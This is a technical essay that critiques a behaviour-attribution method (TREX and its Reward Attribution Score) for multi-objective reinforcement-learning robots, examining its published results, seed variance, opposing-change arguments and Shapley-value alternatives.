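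A researcher could compute a separate score for every pair of objectives. This keeps the most information, but the number of scores grows from three with three objectives to ten with five. To get one number per cluster, the researcher could take the gap between the largest and smallest weighted deviations, which equals the original score when there are two objectives. The researcher could also use the standard deviation of the weighted deviations. With two objectives, this is half the original score, so it ranks the clusters identically.

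With three objectives, these two extensions can disagree. Suppose removing one cluster gives weighted deviations of 0.15, 0 and −0.15, and removing another gives 0.14, 0.14 and −0.14. The gap is larger for the first cluster (0.30 against 0.28), but the standard deviation is larger for the second (0.132 against 0.122). Removing the first cluster exchanges one objective for another and leaves the third unchanged, while removing the second affects all three. Which change in the trade-off counts as bigger depends on what the user wants to know.

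The scores also depend on how the designer divides the reward. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Ant* describes a task with separate rewards for velocity along each axis and for control cost. An alternative setting merges the cost into the two velocity rewards. With the merged rewards, a robot that wastes torque does worse on both objectives, and the two losses partly cancel in the score. With three rewards, the same waste lowers only the third return, so it is easy to see relative to the other two.

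Scores from tasks with different numbers of objectives are not directly comparable, because the weights sum to one. With equal weights, a 30 per cent loss on a single objective produces a score (the gap between the largest and smallest weighted deviation) of 0.15 when there are two objectives, but only 0.10 when there are three.

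## What did the score find in simulated robots, and how much could be chance?

The table lists the cluster with the highest published score for each robot and preference setting. Each arrow goes from the return of the policy trained on all the data to the return of the policy trained without that cluster. For HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the first objective is speed and the second is energy saving. For Ant, the objectives are distance along the x-axis and the y-axis.

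| Robot and weights | Cluster | First return | Second return | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 917 → 769 | 2,420 → 2,441 | 0.170 |
| HalfCheetah (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1,781 → 2,387 | 2,129 → 1,813 | 0.488 |
| HalfCheetah (0.75, 0.25) | 3 | 2,423 → 2,411 | 1,718 → 1,799 | 0.052 |
| Ant (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 913 → 778 | 2,385 → 939 | 0.418 |
| Ant (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1,713 → 1,872 | 1,905 → 1,829 | 0.053 |
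| Ant (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | 2,287 → 2,026 | 1,347 → 1,324 | 0.081 |
| Swimmer (0.25, 0.75) | 3 | 69.8 → 50.3 | 147.9 → 148.1 | 0.071 |
| Swimmer (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 100.2 → 31.9 | 142.1 → 148.4 | 0.363 |
| Swimmer (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | 222.9 → 216.1 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 0.030 |

The HalfCheetah scores omit the preference weights, so they are not comparable with the others. With the weights included throughout, three scores are above 0.2: HalfCheetah and Swimmer at equal weights, and Ant at (0.25, 0.75). The other six are below 0.1.

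### HalfCheetah at equal weights

Removing cluster 0 made HalfCheetah faster but less energy-efficient. Its average speed rose from about 2.6 to 3.8, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' formulas and assuming full 500-step episodes. Removing cluster 2 had the reverse effect. The speed return fell to 1,273, which corresponds to an average speed of about 1.5, and the energy return rose to 2,360.

These changes resemble the effect of changing the weights. The policy trained without cluster 0 had returns close to the expert's 2,442 and 1,741 at (0.75, 0.25). The returns of the policy trained without cluster 2 moved most of the way towards the expert's 1,033 and 2,417 at (0.25, 0.75). Both retrained robots still moved competently, but with a different balance between speed and energy.

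Rajapakse and colleagues then looked at the segments nearest the centre of each cluster. In cluster 0 the robot took small, slow hops, while in clusters 1 and 2 it took longer and faster strides. This fits the returns for clusters 0 and 2, because a policy could well run faster if trained without the slow hops and slower if trained without the long strides.

Cluster 1 is harder to explain. Its strides are supposedly fast, yet removing it raised the speed return by 24 per cent, to 2,206. This could happen if cluster 2 were so much faster than the other two that cluster 1 was still below the dataset's average speed. The recordings include the speed reward at every step, so comparing the clusters' average speeds would show whether this is the case.

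Rajapakse and colleagues also did the visual check after seeing the numbers, so they already expected cluster 0 to contain behaviour that works against speed. A stricter test would be to ask people who had not seen the returns which cluster's removal would make the robot faster.

### A result stated the wrong way round

Rajapakse and colleagues' discussion of cluster 0 states the opposite of what their table and results section show. In the discussion, they write that excluding the cluster improved energy saving and reduced speed, and they conclude that it was mainly responsible for the robot's speed and made the robot less efficient.

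The sign convention makes this mistake easy. A positive relative deviation means that the return fell, so an improvement after removal appears as a negative number. Cluster 0's speed deviation of −0.340 means that the robot got faster after the cluster was removed, but anyone who reads the minus sign as a loss will think it slowed down. Subtracting the full-data return from the complementary return would avoid the problem by giving +0.340.

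Rajapakse and colleagues may instead have confused two clusters, since their sentence would be correct for cluster 2. Either way, the score can't reveal the error because it is unsigned. An engineer who wanted a faster robot and relied on the discussion would add more examples of slow hops to the training data.

### Ant and Swimmer

In Ant at equal weights, removing cluster 0 lowered the two returns by 14 and 13 per cent. Rajapakse and colleagues thought the cluster might contain behaviour that serves both objectives, or that the training data might be too uniform to do without it. In the cluster's segments, the robot moved diagonally, and faster than in the other clusters. Diagonal movement earns both rewards, so they settled on the first explanation.

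The diagonal gait could explain why removing cluster 0 lowered both returns, but so could a general effect of losing data. Removing cluster 1 at the same setting raised both returns, by 7 and 3 per cent, which is better evidence against a general effect. This evidence is weak if cluster 1 is much smaller than cluster 0, and the results tables don't list the cluster sizes.

Ant's largest change occurred at (0.25, 0.75). In cluster 0 the robot moves quickly and leans towards the y-axis. After retraining without this cluster, the y return fell by 61 per cent and the x return by 15 per cent. This fits a specific loss of movement along the y-axis better than it fits the robot falling over and ending its episodes early, which would probably have reduced both returns by similar proportions.

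At the same setting, the robot does not move in the cluster 2 segments that Rajapakse and colleagues show, and removing that cluster changed both returns by less than 1 per cent. This is a useful informal control because a cluster of motionless segments should contribute little to either distance.

At (0.75, 0.25), no removal made much difference in HalfCheetah or Swimmer. In HalfCheetah, the cap on the speed reward may hide some changes. A robot that slows from a speed of 4.5 to 4.1 loses no reward, and the full-data policy's speed return of 2,423 was close to the maximum of 2,500. Swimmer's speed reward has no cap, so a cap can't explain the small changes there.

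### The copies and the expert

The size of these changes can be judged against the difference between the expert and the full-data policy, which was trained with no behaviour removed. In HalfCheetah at (0.25, 0.75), the full-data policy's speed return was 11 per cent below the expert's. In Ant at equal weights, its first return was 17 per cent below. In Swimmer, its speed return was 36 per cent above the expert's at (0.25, 0.75) and 23 per cent below at equal weights.

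We can put these gaps on the same scale as the clusters' scores by treating the expert as one more complementary policy in the score formula. With the weights included, the expert scores higher than every cluster in three of the nine settings.

| Setting | Score of the expert | Highest score of any cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (0.5, 0.5) | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Swimmer (0.25, 0.75) | 0.074 | 0.071 |
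| Swimmer (0.75, 0.25) | 0.056 | 0.030 |

In the second of these settings, the expert's speed return was 51.3. The policy trained on all the data reached 69.8, and the policy trained without cluster 3, the top-scoring cluster, reached 50.3. The policy trained without cluster 3 was also closer to the expert on energy, so it copied the expert better than the full-data policy did. Cluster 3's high score may therefore reflect a flaw in the full-data policy more than the expert's behaviour.

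However, the gap seems to reflect a systematic loss from imitation as well as chance, because the full-data policy fell short of the expert on the first objective in eight of the nine settings. The copies have smaller networks and little training data. The complementary policies share these limitations, so comparing them with the full-data policy rather than the expert removes part of this loss from the comparison.

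Rajapakse and colleagues list the gap first among their limitations. They write that the imitation "may introduce minor behavioural shifts" and propose improving it. "Minor" is fair for HalfCheetah at (0.75, 0.25), where both returns were within 2 per cent of the expert's, but not for a 36 per cent difference in Swimmer's speed. They also name the amount of computing required and the sensitivity to how the segments are encoded and clustered. They do not mention that a second training run on the same data might give different returns.

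### Would a second training run agree?

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish an *agent*, one trained individual, from an *algorithm*, which can produce many different agents. They compare an agent to a single laboratory rat and an algorithm to the rat's subspecies. When they trained 30 agents with the same simple algorithm in the same maze, the best performed much better than the worst.

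A claim that slow hops hold HalfCheetah back is about all policies that could be trained with or without those hops. Rajapakse and colleagues' tables give only one pair of returns for each policy, with no repeated runs or margin of error. They therefore compare individual policies, which Patterson and colleagues liken to comparing two rats.

Two training runs on identical data can differ because each starts from random network parameters and processes the data in a random order. Researchers control most of this randomness with a *seed*, a number that starts the random-number generator. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten HalfCheetah agents with the same settings and different seeds, then split them into two groups of five and averaged each group's results. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a statistical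 test comparing the groups gave p = 0.0016.

That p-value overstates the case. All ten runs came from the same procedure, so a valid test would give such a low value for only about one random split in 600. Either this split was unusual or the test did not suit the data. Henderson and colleagues' confidence intervals are more informative. For PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the average HalfCheetah return over five runs was 3,043, with a 95 per cent interval from 1,920 to 4,165. The interval extends 37 per cent either side of the average, and single runs would vary more.

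More runs don't always solve the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games. The median scores from two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20 per cent. The paper recommends publishing a range of plausible values instead of a single figure, and averaging only the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of extreme runs.

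Agarwal and colleagues also warn against reporting the best score an agent reaches during training. In their tests, this practice changed the results by more than the real difference between the algorithms. Rajapakse and colleagues keep the version of each policy with the highest weighted return. If they used the same test episodes to choose the version and to measure its returns, the published returns for every policy are somewhat too high, though by different amounts. Returns also vary between episodes for a single trained agent. *Let's Play Again* (2019) found that individual Atari agents had quite different distributions of scores, which can affect which agent is chosen as the best.

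All these agents learned by trial and error, so an unlucky start could change the data they later collected. Policies that learn from fixed recordings avoid this and may vary less. Zhu and colleagues trained each of their models with three seeds. Their decision transformer with preference weights, trained on expert HalfCheetah data, reached a hypervolume of 5.73 million, with a standard error below 0.01 million.

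This is only mildly reassuring about TREX. Zhu and colleagues' model learned from 50,000 episodes, and hypervolume describes the whole front. If the policy at equal weights drifted towards speed, the hypervolume would barely change, but the Reward Attribution Score measures this drift. Other models in the same experiments were far less stable. For example, behavioural cloning without preference weights reached a hypervolume of 0.84 million in Ant, with a standard error of 0.60 million.

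### Where chance matters most

The published returns give some idea of the random variation in TREX. In HalfCheetah at (0.75, 0.25), all six complementary policies had speed returns within 2 per cent of the full-data policy's and energy returns within 5 per cent. Each came from a separate training run, so large random differences would have been visible, and chance probably plays a small part at that setting.

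Chance could affect the balance between speed and energy more at equal weights. The policies trained without clusters 0 and 1 have almost identical weighted returns, 2,100 and 2,105, but the first has 180 units more speed return and 191 units less energy return. Rajapakse and colleagues select policies by weighted return, which hardly distinguishes between these two balances, so small random differences in training or testing could decide which balance the selected policy has. HalfCheetah's highest score may therefore come from the setting where the balance varies most by chance.

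The full-data policy's weighted return was only 1,955, although it learned from more data than either of the other two policies. Clusters 0 and 1 may both have been harmful to imitate, or this one training run may have gone badly. If the run went badly, all three deviations were measured against a poor baseline. If a typical full-data policy matched the expert's speed return of 1,975, the puzzling 24 per cent gain from removing cluster 1 would shrink to 12 per cent.

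Random variation also raises the score on average, because the score is an absolute value. Suppose that a cluster has no effect, but that each training run shifts the speed return by 10 per cent (one standard deviation) and the energy return by half as much in the opposite direction. At equal weights, the balance of one policy then varies by

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075

The difference between two independently trained policies has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.106. If that difference follows a bell curve, this useless cluster would score about 0.8 × 0.106 = 0.085 on average. Six of the nine top scores calculated with the weights are below 0.085.

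This shows that a score of 0.07 means little without an estimate of the variation. It doesn't show that those six results are noise, because the actual variation is unknown and probably differs between settings. The scores at the top of the ranking are especially suspect, because the highest of several uninformative scores is usually above their average. The results for Ant at (0.25, 0.75) and for HalfCheetah and Swimmer at equal weights are more likely to recur if the experiments are repeated, since their weighted scores range from 0.24 to 0.42.

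### Repeating the training

The most direct remedy is to train every policy several times with different seeds. In the example above, 28 runs of each policy would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.106 to 0.02. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) discusses how to choose the number of runs with this kind of reasoning, called power analysis. The researchers would have to average the returns before calculating the score, because if they calculated 28 scores and averaged those, the useless cluster would still score about 0.085.

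Training each of the 42 policies in Rajapakse and colleagues' tables 28 times would take 1,176 runs, and they already describe the analysis as computationally intensive. Repeating only the nine full-data policies, perhaps ten times each, would be a first step that needs less computation. If the complementary policies vary about as much, the spread of the returns would show which deviations are too large to be ordinary variation.

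Chance also affects the clusters, because k-means starts from random centres and may group the segments differently on a second run. Rajapakse and colleagues suggest choosing the starting centres with Highlights, the method for finding important states. This could make the clusters more repeatable, but researchers would still need to check whether the same segments stay together across runs.

Repeated runs can also reveal effects that an average would hide. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from the distribution of models that a dataset could produce. They define an example's influence as the difference between this distribution with and without the example, measured by the change in average, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. In a simple curve-fitting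 task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average only modestly but made the models' predictions much less certain. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

The same could happen with a robot. Suppose the full-data policies always reach a speed return of 1,800, but without some cluster, half of the training runs produce a robot that sprints, with a return of 2,400, and half produce one that walks, with a return of 1,200. The average effect on speed is zero. But a researcher who trained only one complementary policy would see the speed return rise or fall by 33 per cent, depending on the seed, and attribute the change to the missing behaviour.

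Similarly, *f-INE* (2025) found that three existing methods for estimating a training example's influence gave inconsistent results when only the order of the training data changed. It notes that data with little apparent influence in one run may matter in the next, and proposes a statistical test to replace single-run scores.

### Removing random segments

Even with many seeds, removing a cluster could change the policy simply because it leaves less training data, whichever behaviour is removed. With three clusters, each removal deletes on average a third of an already small dataset. In HalfCheetah at (0.25, 0.75), removing cluster 0 lowered the speed return by 16 per cent and removing cluster 1 lowered it by 15 per cent, while each removal raised the energy return by less than 1 per cent. These similar effects could mean that any loss of data slows the robot at that setting. Removing cluster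 2 changed almost nothing, but that cluster may contain little data.

To test this, a researcher could delete the same number of segments at random, train a policy on the rest and calculate the score. For a cluster of 275 of the 825 segments, the researcher might do this 19 times, with a new random selection each time. If the cluster were no different from a random selection, its score would be the highest of the 20 scores only one time in 20. Each random comparison should also use a new training seed, so that the scores include the usual variation between training runs.

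A fair comparison would delete random stretches of the same lengths as those in the cluster, rather than just the same number of segments, because each segment shares five steps with each of its neighbours. If a third of the segments are deleted at random, each neighbour of a deleted segment has about a two-thirds chance of staying, so on average almost seven of the deleted segment's 20 steps remain in the data. If a cluster consists of long unbroken stretches, deleting it leaves hardly any of its steps, so the random removals would delete less information.

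For HalfCheetah at equal weights, if random removals usually left the speed return near 1,800, the rise to 2,387 would be good evidence that the slow hops in cluster 0 matter. But if they produced returns anywhere from 1,300 to 2,400, the match between the hops and the higher speed could be a coincidence.

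## Do opposing changes show that a behaviour drives the trade-off?

Rajapakse and colleagues give a reason to trust a result like cluster 0's even without random removals. If removing a cluster lowers every return, the remaining data may simply be worse and produce a less competent robot. But worse data would not normally raise any return. So when one return rises and another falls, they conclude that the cluster probably matters to the balance between the objectives. They call such opposing changes "the most robust evidence of an agent's internal trade-off logic".

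A general loss of competence is a poor explanation for an opposing change. But concluding that a behaviour drives the trade-off also requires that unimportant clusters rarely produce opposing changes, and there are good reasons to think they often do.

### Small disturbances of a well-trained policy

Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns, and suppose training has found the network parameters that maximise the weighted return w₁J₁ + w₂J₂. If this maximum is smooth, a small change in the parameters leaves the weighted return almost unchanged. It can't raise the weighted return, because this is the maximum. Nor can it lower it in proportion to the size of the change, because the reverse change would then raise it. So for every small change

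w₁ dJ₁ + w₂ dJ₂ = 0, or dJ₂ = −(w₁/w₂) dJ₁

With positive weights, the two returns either both stay the same or move in opposite directions. The derivation doesn't depend on what caused the change, so deleting an important behaviour, deleting random segments or starting from a different seed would all have this effect if the disturbance is small.

The earlier example with a single torque a shows this. Its speed value was −4(a − 1)² and its energy value was −a², and the total was highest at a = 0.8. Raising the torque to 0.85 raises the speed value by 0.07 and lowers the energy value by 0.08. Lowering it to 0.75 lowers the speed value by 0.09 and raises the energy value by 0.08.

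The result doesn't depend on the user's weights either. Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, call a point *Pareto-stationary* if some non-negative weights that sum to one make the weighted gradients of the objectives cancel. They prove that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary when the objectives are smooth. With two objectives, this is because there is a direction less than 90 degrees from both gradients unless they point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero, and a small step in that direction improves both objectives. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, turned this into a training method that follows such a direction and converges to a Pareto-stationary point. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025)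 applies the same definition to a policy's returns.

A Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal, so the converse doesn't hold in general. Sener and Koltun (2018) note this in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, which adapts Désidéri's method to large neural networks. *VORTEX* (2025) proves the converse for convex problems, but problems involving neural networks are generally not convex (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Every small disturbance to a robot could therefore produce opposing changes in its two objectives, even if a completely different gait would be better on both.

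Larger disturbances can lower both returns. Suppose the robot in the torque example also has 40 balance settings, and an error in any of them subtracts the square of that error from both the speed and energy values. If every setting is off by 0.05, both values lose 0.1. With a torque of 0.85 as well, speed changes by −0.03 and energy by −0.18. This is the general loss of competence that Rajapakse and colleagues have in mind. They are right that opposing changes suggest a different cause, but that cause may be only a slight disturbance.

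### The signs follow the task

The next table counts the directions of change in Rajapakse and colleagues' published returns.

| Robot | Clusters removed | Opposing changes | Both returns fell | Both returns rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Swimmer | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Ant | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

One of HalfCheetah's ten opposing changes is negligible, since the speed return rose by only 0.05 from 917. Even so, the robot predicts whether a change is opposing far better than the cluster does. Guessing "opposing" for every HalfCheetah and Swimmer cluster and "same direction" for every Ant cluster, without looking at any behaviour, would be right for 29 of the 33 clusters.

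Rajapakse and colleagues attribute this pattern to the tasks, because speed and energy conflict in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, while Ant's two distances need not conflict. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens their argument about individual clusters. Suppose half of HalfCheetah's clusters are important, that important clusters always produce opposing changes, and that unimportant ones do so 80 per cent of the time. Observing an opposing change then raises the probability that a cluster is important from 50 to only 56 per cent.

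In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, speed and energy use can conflict even without a well-trained policy, because anything that makes the robot push harder tends to increase both, whether or not its policy is on the Pareto front. In Ant, a more active robot can travel further along both axes.

Small disturbances to an Ant policy on the Pareto front should still move the two returns in opposite directions, but the full-data policies were probably not on the front. At two of the three preference settings, the expert had higher returns than the full-data policy on both objectives. Those full-data policies had room to improve on both, so a disturbance could raise or lower both returns together.

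Opposing changes are rarer in Ant, so they would be better evidence there. The only one came from removing cluster 2 at equal weights, which raised the first return by 9 per cent and lowered the second by 4 per cent. Ant's more convincing results came from removing the diagonal gait and the run towards the y-axis. Each removal lowered both returns, so these results would be weak evidence if opposing changes were the test of whether a behaviour drives the trade-off.

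### A dataset of slow and fast strides

Imitation can also produce opposing changes even when no behaviour has a special role. Suppose a robot runs with a torque of 0.4 in half of a dataset and 0.8 in the other half, in identical states. A network trained to minimise the squared error between its actions and the recorded ones will output the average, 0.6. Suppose also that the speed return is 2,500 times the torque, and the energy return is 2,500 minus 1,500 times the square of the torque.

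| Training data | Torque | Speed return | Energy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 0.6 | 1,500 | 1,960 |
| Without the slow half | 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,540 |
| Without the fast half | 0.4 | 1,000 | 2,260 |

Deleting either the slow half or the fast half produces opposing changes. At equal weights, the Reward Attribution Score is 0.27 for the slow half and 0.24 for the fast half. Each half affects the trade-off only because it is slower or faster than average, but these scores make both appear to drive it.

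Now suppose that a third of the segments are slow, a third are fast, and a third have a torque of 0.6. Deleting the segments with a torque of 0.6 leaves the average at 0.6, so that cluster scores zero. But a policy trained only on those segments would make the same trade-off as one trained on the whole dataset. A common behaviour can therefore score zero because it is typical of the dataset.

### Could the recorded rewards give the same answer?

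If the retrained policies mostly reproduce averages, a researcher could estimate the effect of a removal without training anything. Let p be the cluster's share of the segments, m the average return of the whole dataset and m_c the average return of the cluster, with both averages scaled to a full episode. Removing the cluster then changes the average return by

p/(1 − p) × (m − m_c)

For the slow half of the invented dataset, p is 0.5, so the formula predicts that removing it will raise the speed return by 1,500 − 1,000 = 500, which is exactly right. The dataset's average energy return is 1,900, so the formula predicts that the energy return will fall by 360, which is fairly close to the retrained policy's actual fall of 420.

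TREX's users already have the recorded rewards required for this calculation. Retraining is worth doing only if it reveals something these averages do not.

Retraining could contradict the formula when a behaviour's benefit comes later. Suppose HalfCheetah crouches before each leap. The crouches earn little speed reward, so the formula predicts that the robot would be faster without them. But a policy trained without crouches may be unable to leap, and the retrained robot would then be slower. That difference between the predicted and actual returns would be evidence that what follows the crouch depends on it.

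Rajapakse and colleagues' tables don't list the clusters' average rewards or sizes, so readers can't calculate this gap. HalfCheetah at equal weights still allows a partial check. It has three clusters, so the three reduced datasets together contain every segment exactly twice. If each policy reproduces its dataset's average and the clusters are equally large, the mean return of the three complementary policies should equal the full-data policy's return.

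For speed, this mean is 10 per cent above the full-data policy's return of 1,781 but only 1 per cent below the expert's 1,975. Unequal cluster sizes would not explain the 10 per cent gap. Cluster 2 would have to contain less than 8 per cent of the segments, and removing so few could not have slowed the robot as much as it did unless their speed rewards were far above the cap. So simple averaging cannot explain all four returns as published. Averaging would fit much better if the full-data policy had matched the expert's speed, which adds to the suspicion that this policy's training run went badly.

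For Ant at (0.25, 0.75), the robot stands still in the segments shown for cluster 2, so these segments should be below the dataset's average on both distances. If such segments made up a tenth of the data, removing them should raise both returns by several per cent, but the returns rose by only 0.3 and 0.9 per cent. The cluster may be tiny, or the policy may not simply average its data. The segments shown may also be unrepresentative, since the cluster visibly contains two or more separate groups.

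The averaging model is too simple for TREX's policies, which are decision transformers. A decision transformer given a high target for speed may copy the fast segments rather than average all of them. But the recordings for each setting come from one expert with one set of preference weights, so their returns probably differ too little for the targets to help the network much in distinguishing a slow hop from a long stride.

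### When removal improves the policy

The stationarity argument assumes that the full-data policy maximises the weighted return. If it did, removing a cluster could not raise the expected weighted return. But in HalfCheetah at equal weights, removing either cluster 0 or cluster 1 raised the measured weighted return by more than 7 per cent from 1,955.

Across the three robots, 13 of the 33 removals raised the weighted return. Some of the increases are too small to be meaningful, but removing cluster 2 raised Swimmer's return by 10 per cent at equal weights. The full-data policies learn by imitation, so it isn't surprising that they fall short of the maximum.

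The trade-off rates also differ from the prediction. At equal weights, a small change to the best policy should trade one unit of energy return for one unit of speed return. Removing cluster 0 from HalfCheetah's data lowered energy return by only 0.52 units for each unit of speed return gained, and removing cluster 1 lowered it by 0.29.

The two improved policies fit the prediction much better when compared with each other, since the differences between their returns give a rate of 1.06. Stationarity could therefore explain the difference between these two policies, but it can't explain the much larger difference between either of them and the full-data policy.

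The size and direction of the changes still give some useful information. For each removal, we can calculate the change in the weighted return, w₁ΔJ₁ + w₂ΔJ₂, and the shift in balance, w₁ΔJ₁ − w₂ΔJ₂. ΔJ is the complementary policy's return minus the full-data policy's, so a positive shift in balance favours speed.

| Removed cluster (HalfCheetah, equal weights) | Change in weighted return | Shift towards speed |
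|---|---|---|
| 0 | +145 | +461 |
| 1 | +150 | +275 |
| 2 | −139 | −370 |

Removing cluster 0 or cluster 1 improved the policy by about the same amount, but removing cluster 0 shifted the balance further. The weighted return alone would give no reason to prefer one removal to the other.

The order of the three shifts doesn't depend on the full-data policy, because subtracting the same baseline from every result can't reorder them. The robot trained without cluster 0 had 1,114 units more speed return and 547 units less energy return than the one trained without cluster 2. If repeated training runs confirmed this difference, it would be good evidence that the slow hops and the long strides shift the copied policy in opposite directions.

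The ranking by Reward Attribution Score is less reliable because the score ignores sign and depends on the baseline. With the weights included and the full-data policy's returns as the baseline, cluster 0 (slow hops) scores 0.24 and cluster 2 (long strides) scores 0.20. If the baseline is instead the average returns of the three complementary policies, cluster 0 scores 0.17 and cluster 2 scores 0.25, which makes the long strides the most influential cluster.

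### Measuring conflict directly

Opposing changes don't show how severe a conflict is, even when a policy is at its best. Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem in which a policy is a point on a plane and each objective rewards it for being close to a target. In their example of *aligned* objectives, the targets are at (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.2), and each reward is minus the squared distance to its target. Ignoring a small extra penalty in their set-up, a policy halfway between the targets earns −0.02 on both objectives. Moving it to (1.15, 1.15) lowers the first reward by 0.025 and raises the second by 0.015.

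These are opposing changes, although the objectives hardly conflict. A policy at one target is only 0.28 units from the other. In Zhang and colleagues' example of strong conflict, the targets are 4 units apart, and a small step from one towards the other also improves one reward and worsens the other.

To measure the conflict itself, Zhang and colleagues compare where different policies go. They take K *basis policies*, a small set from which the best policy for any preference weights can be mixed. For each one, d_k is the probability of being in a given state and taking a given action at a given time step, and d̄ is the average of these probabilities over the K policies. The *objective conflict coefficient* is

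Γ = the largest value of Σ (d_k − d̄)² / d̄

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and the largest value is taken over all policies and time steps. The coefficient is 0 if the policies behave identically. It can't exceed K − 1, which it reaches when no two policies share any state and action.

Suppose there are two basis policies that can only hop or stride. If one policy hops 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, each movement averages 50 per cent, and Γ is 0.3²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 = 0.36. If one always hops and the other always strides, Γ is 1.

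Zhang and colleagues introduced the coefficient to study how hard it is to learn policies for many preferences at once. They measure this difficulty by *regret*, the total return lost compared with always using the best policy for the current weights. Their upper bound on regret grows with √(1 + Γ), so with two basis policies the bound is about 1.4 times as high when the policies never overlap as when they are identical.

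One experiment kept the environment's dynamics fixed and moved two goals apart. It then measured how much regret fell with *routing*, which sends each recorded trajectory to the policy that would earn the most reward under the current weights and trains only that policy on it.

| Distance between goals | Conflict coefficient | Reduction in regret from routing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 5.77 |
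| 8 | 1.00 | 36.03 |

The coefficient Γ rises with the distance, as a measure of conflict should. However, it is already 0.74 at a distance of 2, and it rises by only about a third from there to a distance of 8, while the benefit of routing increases sixfold. Once two policies have little overlap, Γ is barely sensitive to further increases in the distance between their goals.

A more basic limitation of the coefficient as a measure of trade-offs is that it compares behaviour rather than returns. Suppose a submarine can collect treasure to its left or right, and either route is ideal for both objectives. If one basis policy goes left and the other goes right, Γ is close to 1, even though neither objective has to be sacrificed for the other. Similarly, an Ant policy trained only to run along the x-axis would probably share few states with one trained only to run along the y-axis, so Γ could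 be high even though a diagonal run earns much of both rewards.

The coefficient also doesn't identify which behaviour matters, because it describes a task and a set of policies. For HalfCheetah, it could show that a policy trained for speed moves differently from one trained to save energy, but not whether slow hops limited the robot's performance.

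## What if behaviours matter only in combination?

Removing one cluster at a time measures what a behaviour adds when every other behaviour is still in the training data. The result can mislead if two behaviours can replace each other, or if neither works alone.

In this invented example, a HalfCheetah dataset always contains ordinary walking and may also contain four other clusters: long strides, quick strides, crouches and leaps. A policy trained on the walking alone has a speed return of 1,000 and an energy return of 2,400. Long strides and quick strides are substitutes, since either teaches the robot to run faster and having both adds nothing further. Crouches and leaps help only together, because the robot can't leap without crouching first and gains nothing from a crouch without a leap. The table lists the speed return and then the energy return for all 16 combinations.

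| Strides in the data | Crouches and leaps not both present | Crouches and leaps both present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 / 2,400 | 1,400 / 2,240 |
| Long strides only | 1,600 / 2,160 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| Quick strides only | 1,600 / 2,160 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| Both | 1,600 / 2,160 | 2,000 / 2,000 |

Removing either long strides or quick strides alone from the full dataset changes neither return, but removing both would cut the speed return by 600. Because of this *redundancy*, each cluster scores zero. Removing either crouches or leaps alone lowers the speed return by 400 and raises the energy return by 160. The gain in speed requires both clusters, which is *synergy*, yet each gets full credit for it. The four effects on speed add up to 800, but the clusters together add 1,000, because leave-one-out misses the 600 from running and counts the 400 from leaping twice.

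Researchers who study the value of training examples know the redundancy problem well. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates it with a small classifier whose decisions don't change when one point is removed from any group of similar points, so only a point alone in its group scores above zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves more generally that if one example of each kind is enough and the dataset has at least two of each, every example has a leave-one-out value of zero.

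Rajapakse and colleagues remove whole clusters, which avoids this problem among near-identical segments. But two clusters can still replace each other, and k-means can create such a pair by splitting one gait in two. Redundancy might be why removing any single cluster made little difference to HalfCheetah at (0.75, 0.25), though the cap on the speed reward could also be the reason.

Removing clusters in pairs would help distinguish these explanations. In the invented dataset, removing both kinds of stride lowers speed return by 600 units, while removing either kind alone has no effect. Removing both crouches and leaps lowers it by 400, while the reductions from removing each alone add up to 800. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects indicates redundancy, and a smaller one indicates synergy.

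### Sharing the credit

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, takes every combination into account. Imagine adding the clusters to the dataset one at a time, retraining after each addition and recording the change in return. A cluster's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(Pᵢ with i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the set of clusters that come before cluster i, and v(S) is the return of a policy trained on the set S. If the clusters are added in the order long strides, crouches, quick strides, leaps, the speed return changes by 600, 0, 0 and 400. Long strides get 600 only when they come before quick strides, which happens in half of the 24 orders, so their value is 300. Crouches get 400 only when they come after leaps, which also happens in half of the orders, so their value is 200. The same calculation on the energy returns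 gives each cluster's value for energy.

| Cluster | Leave-one-out, speed | Leave-one-out, energy | Shapley, speed | Shapley, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 0 | 0 | +300 | −120 |
| Quick strides | 0 | 0 | +300 | −120 |
| Crouches | +400 | −160 | +200 | −80 |
| Leaps | +400 | −160 | +200 | −80 |
| Sum | +800 | −320 | +1,000 | −400 |

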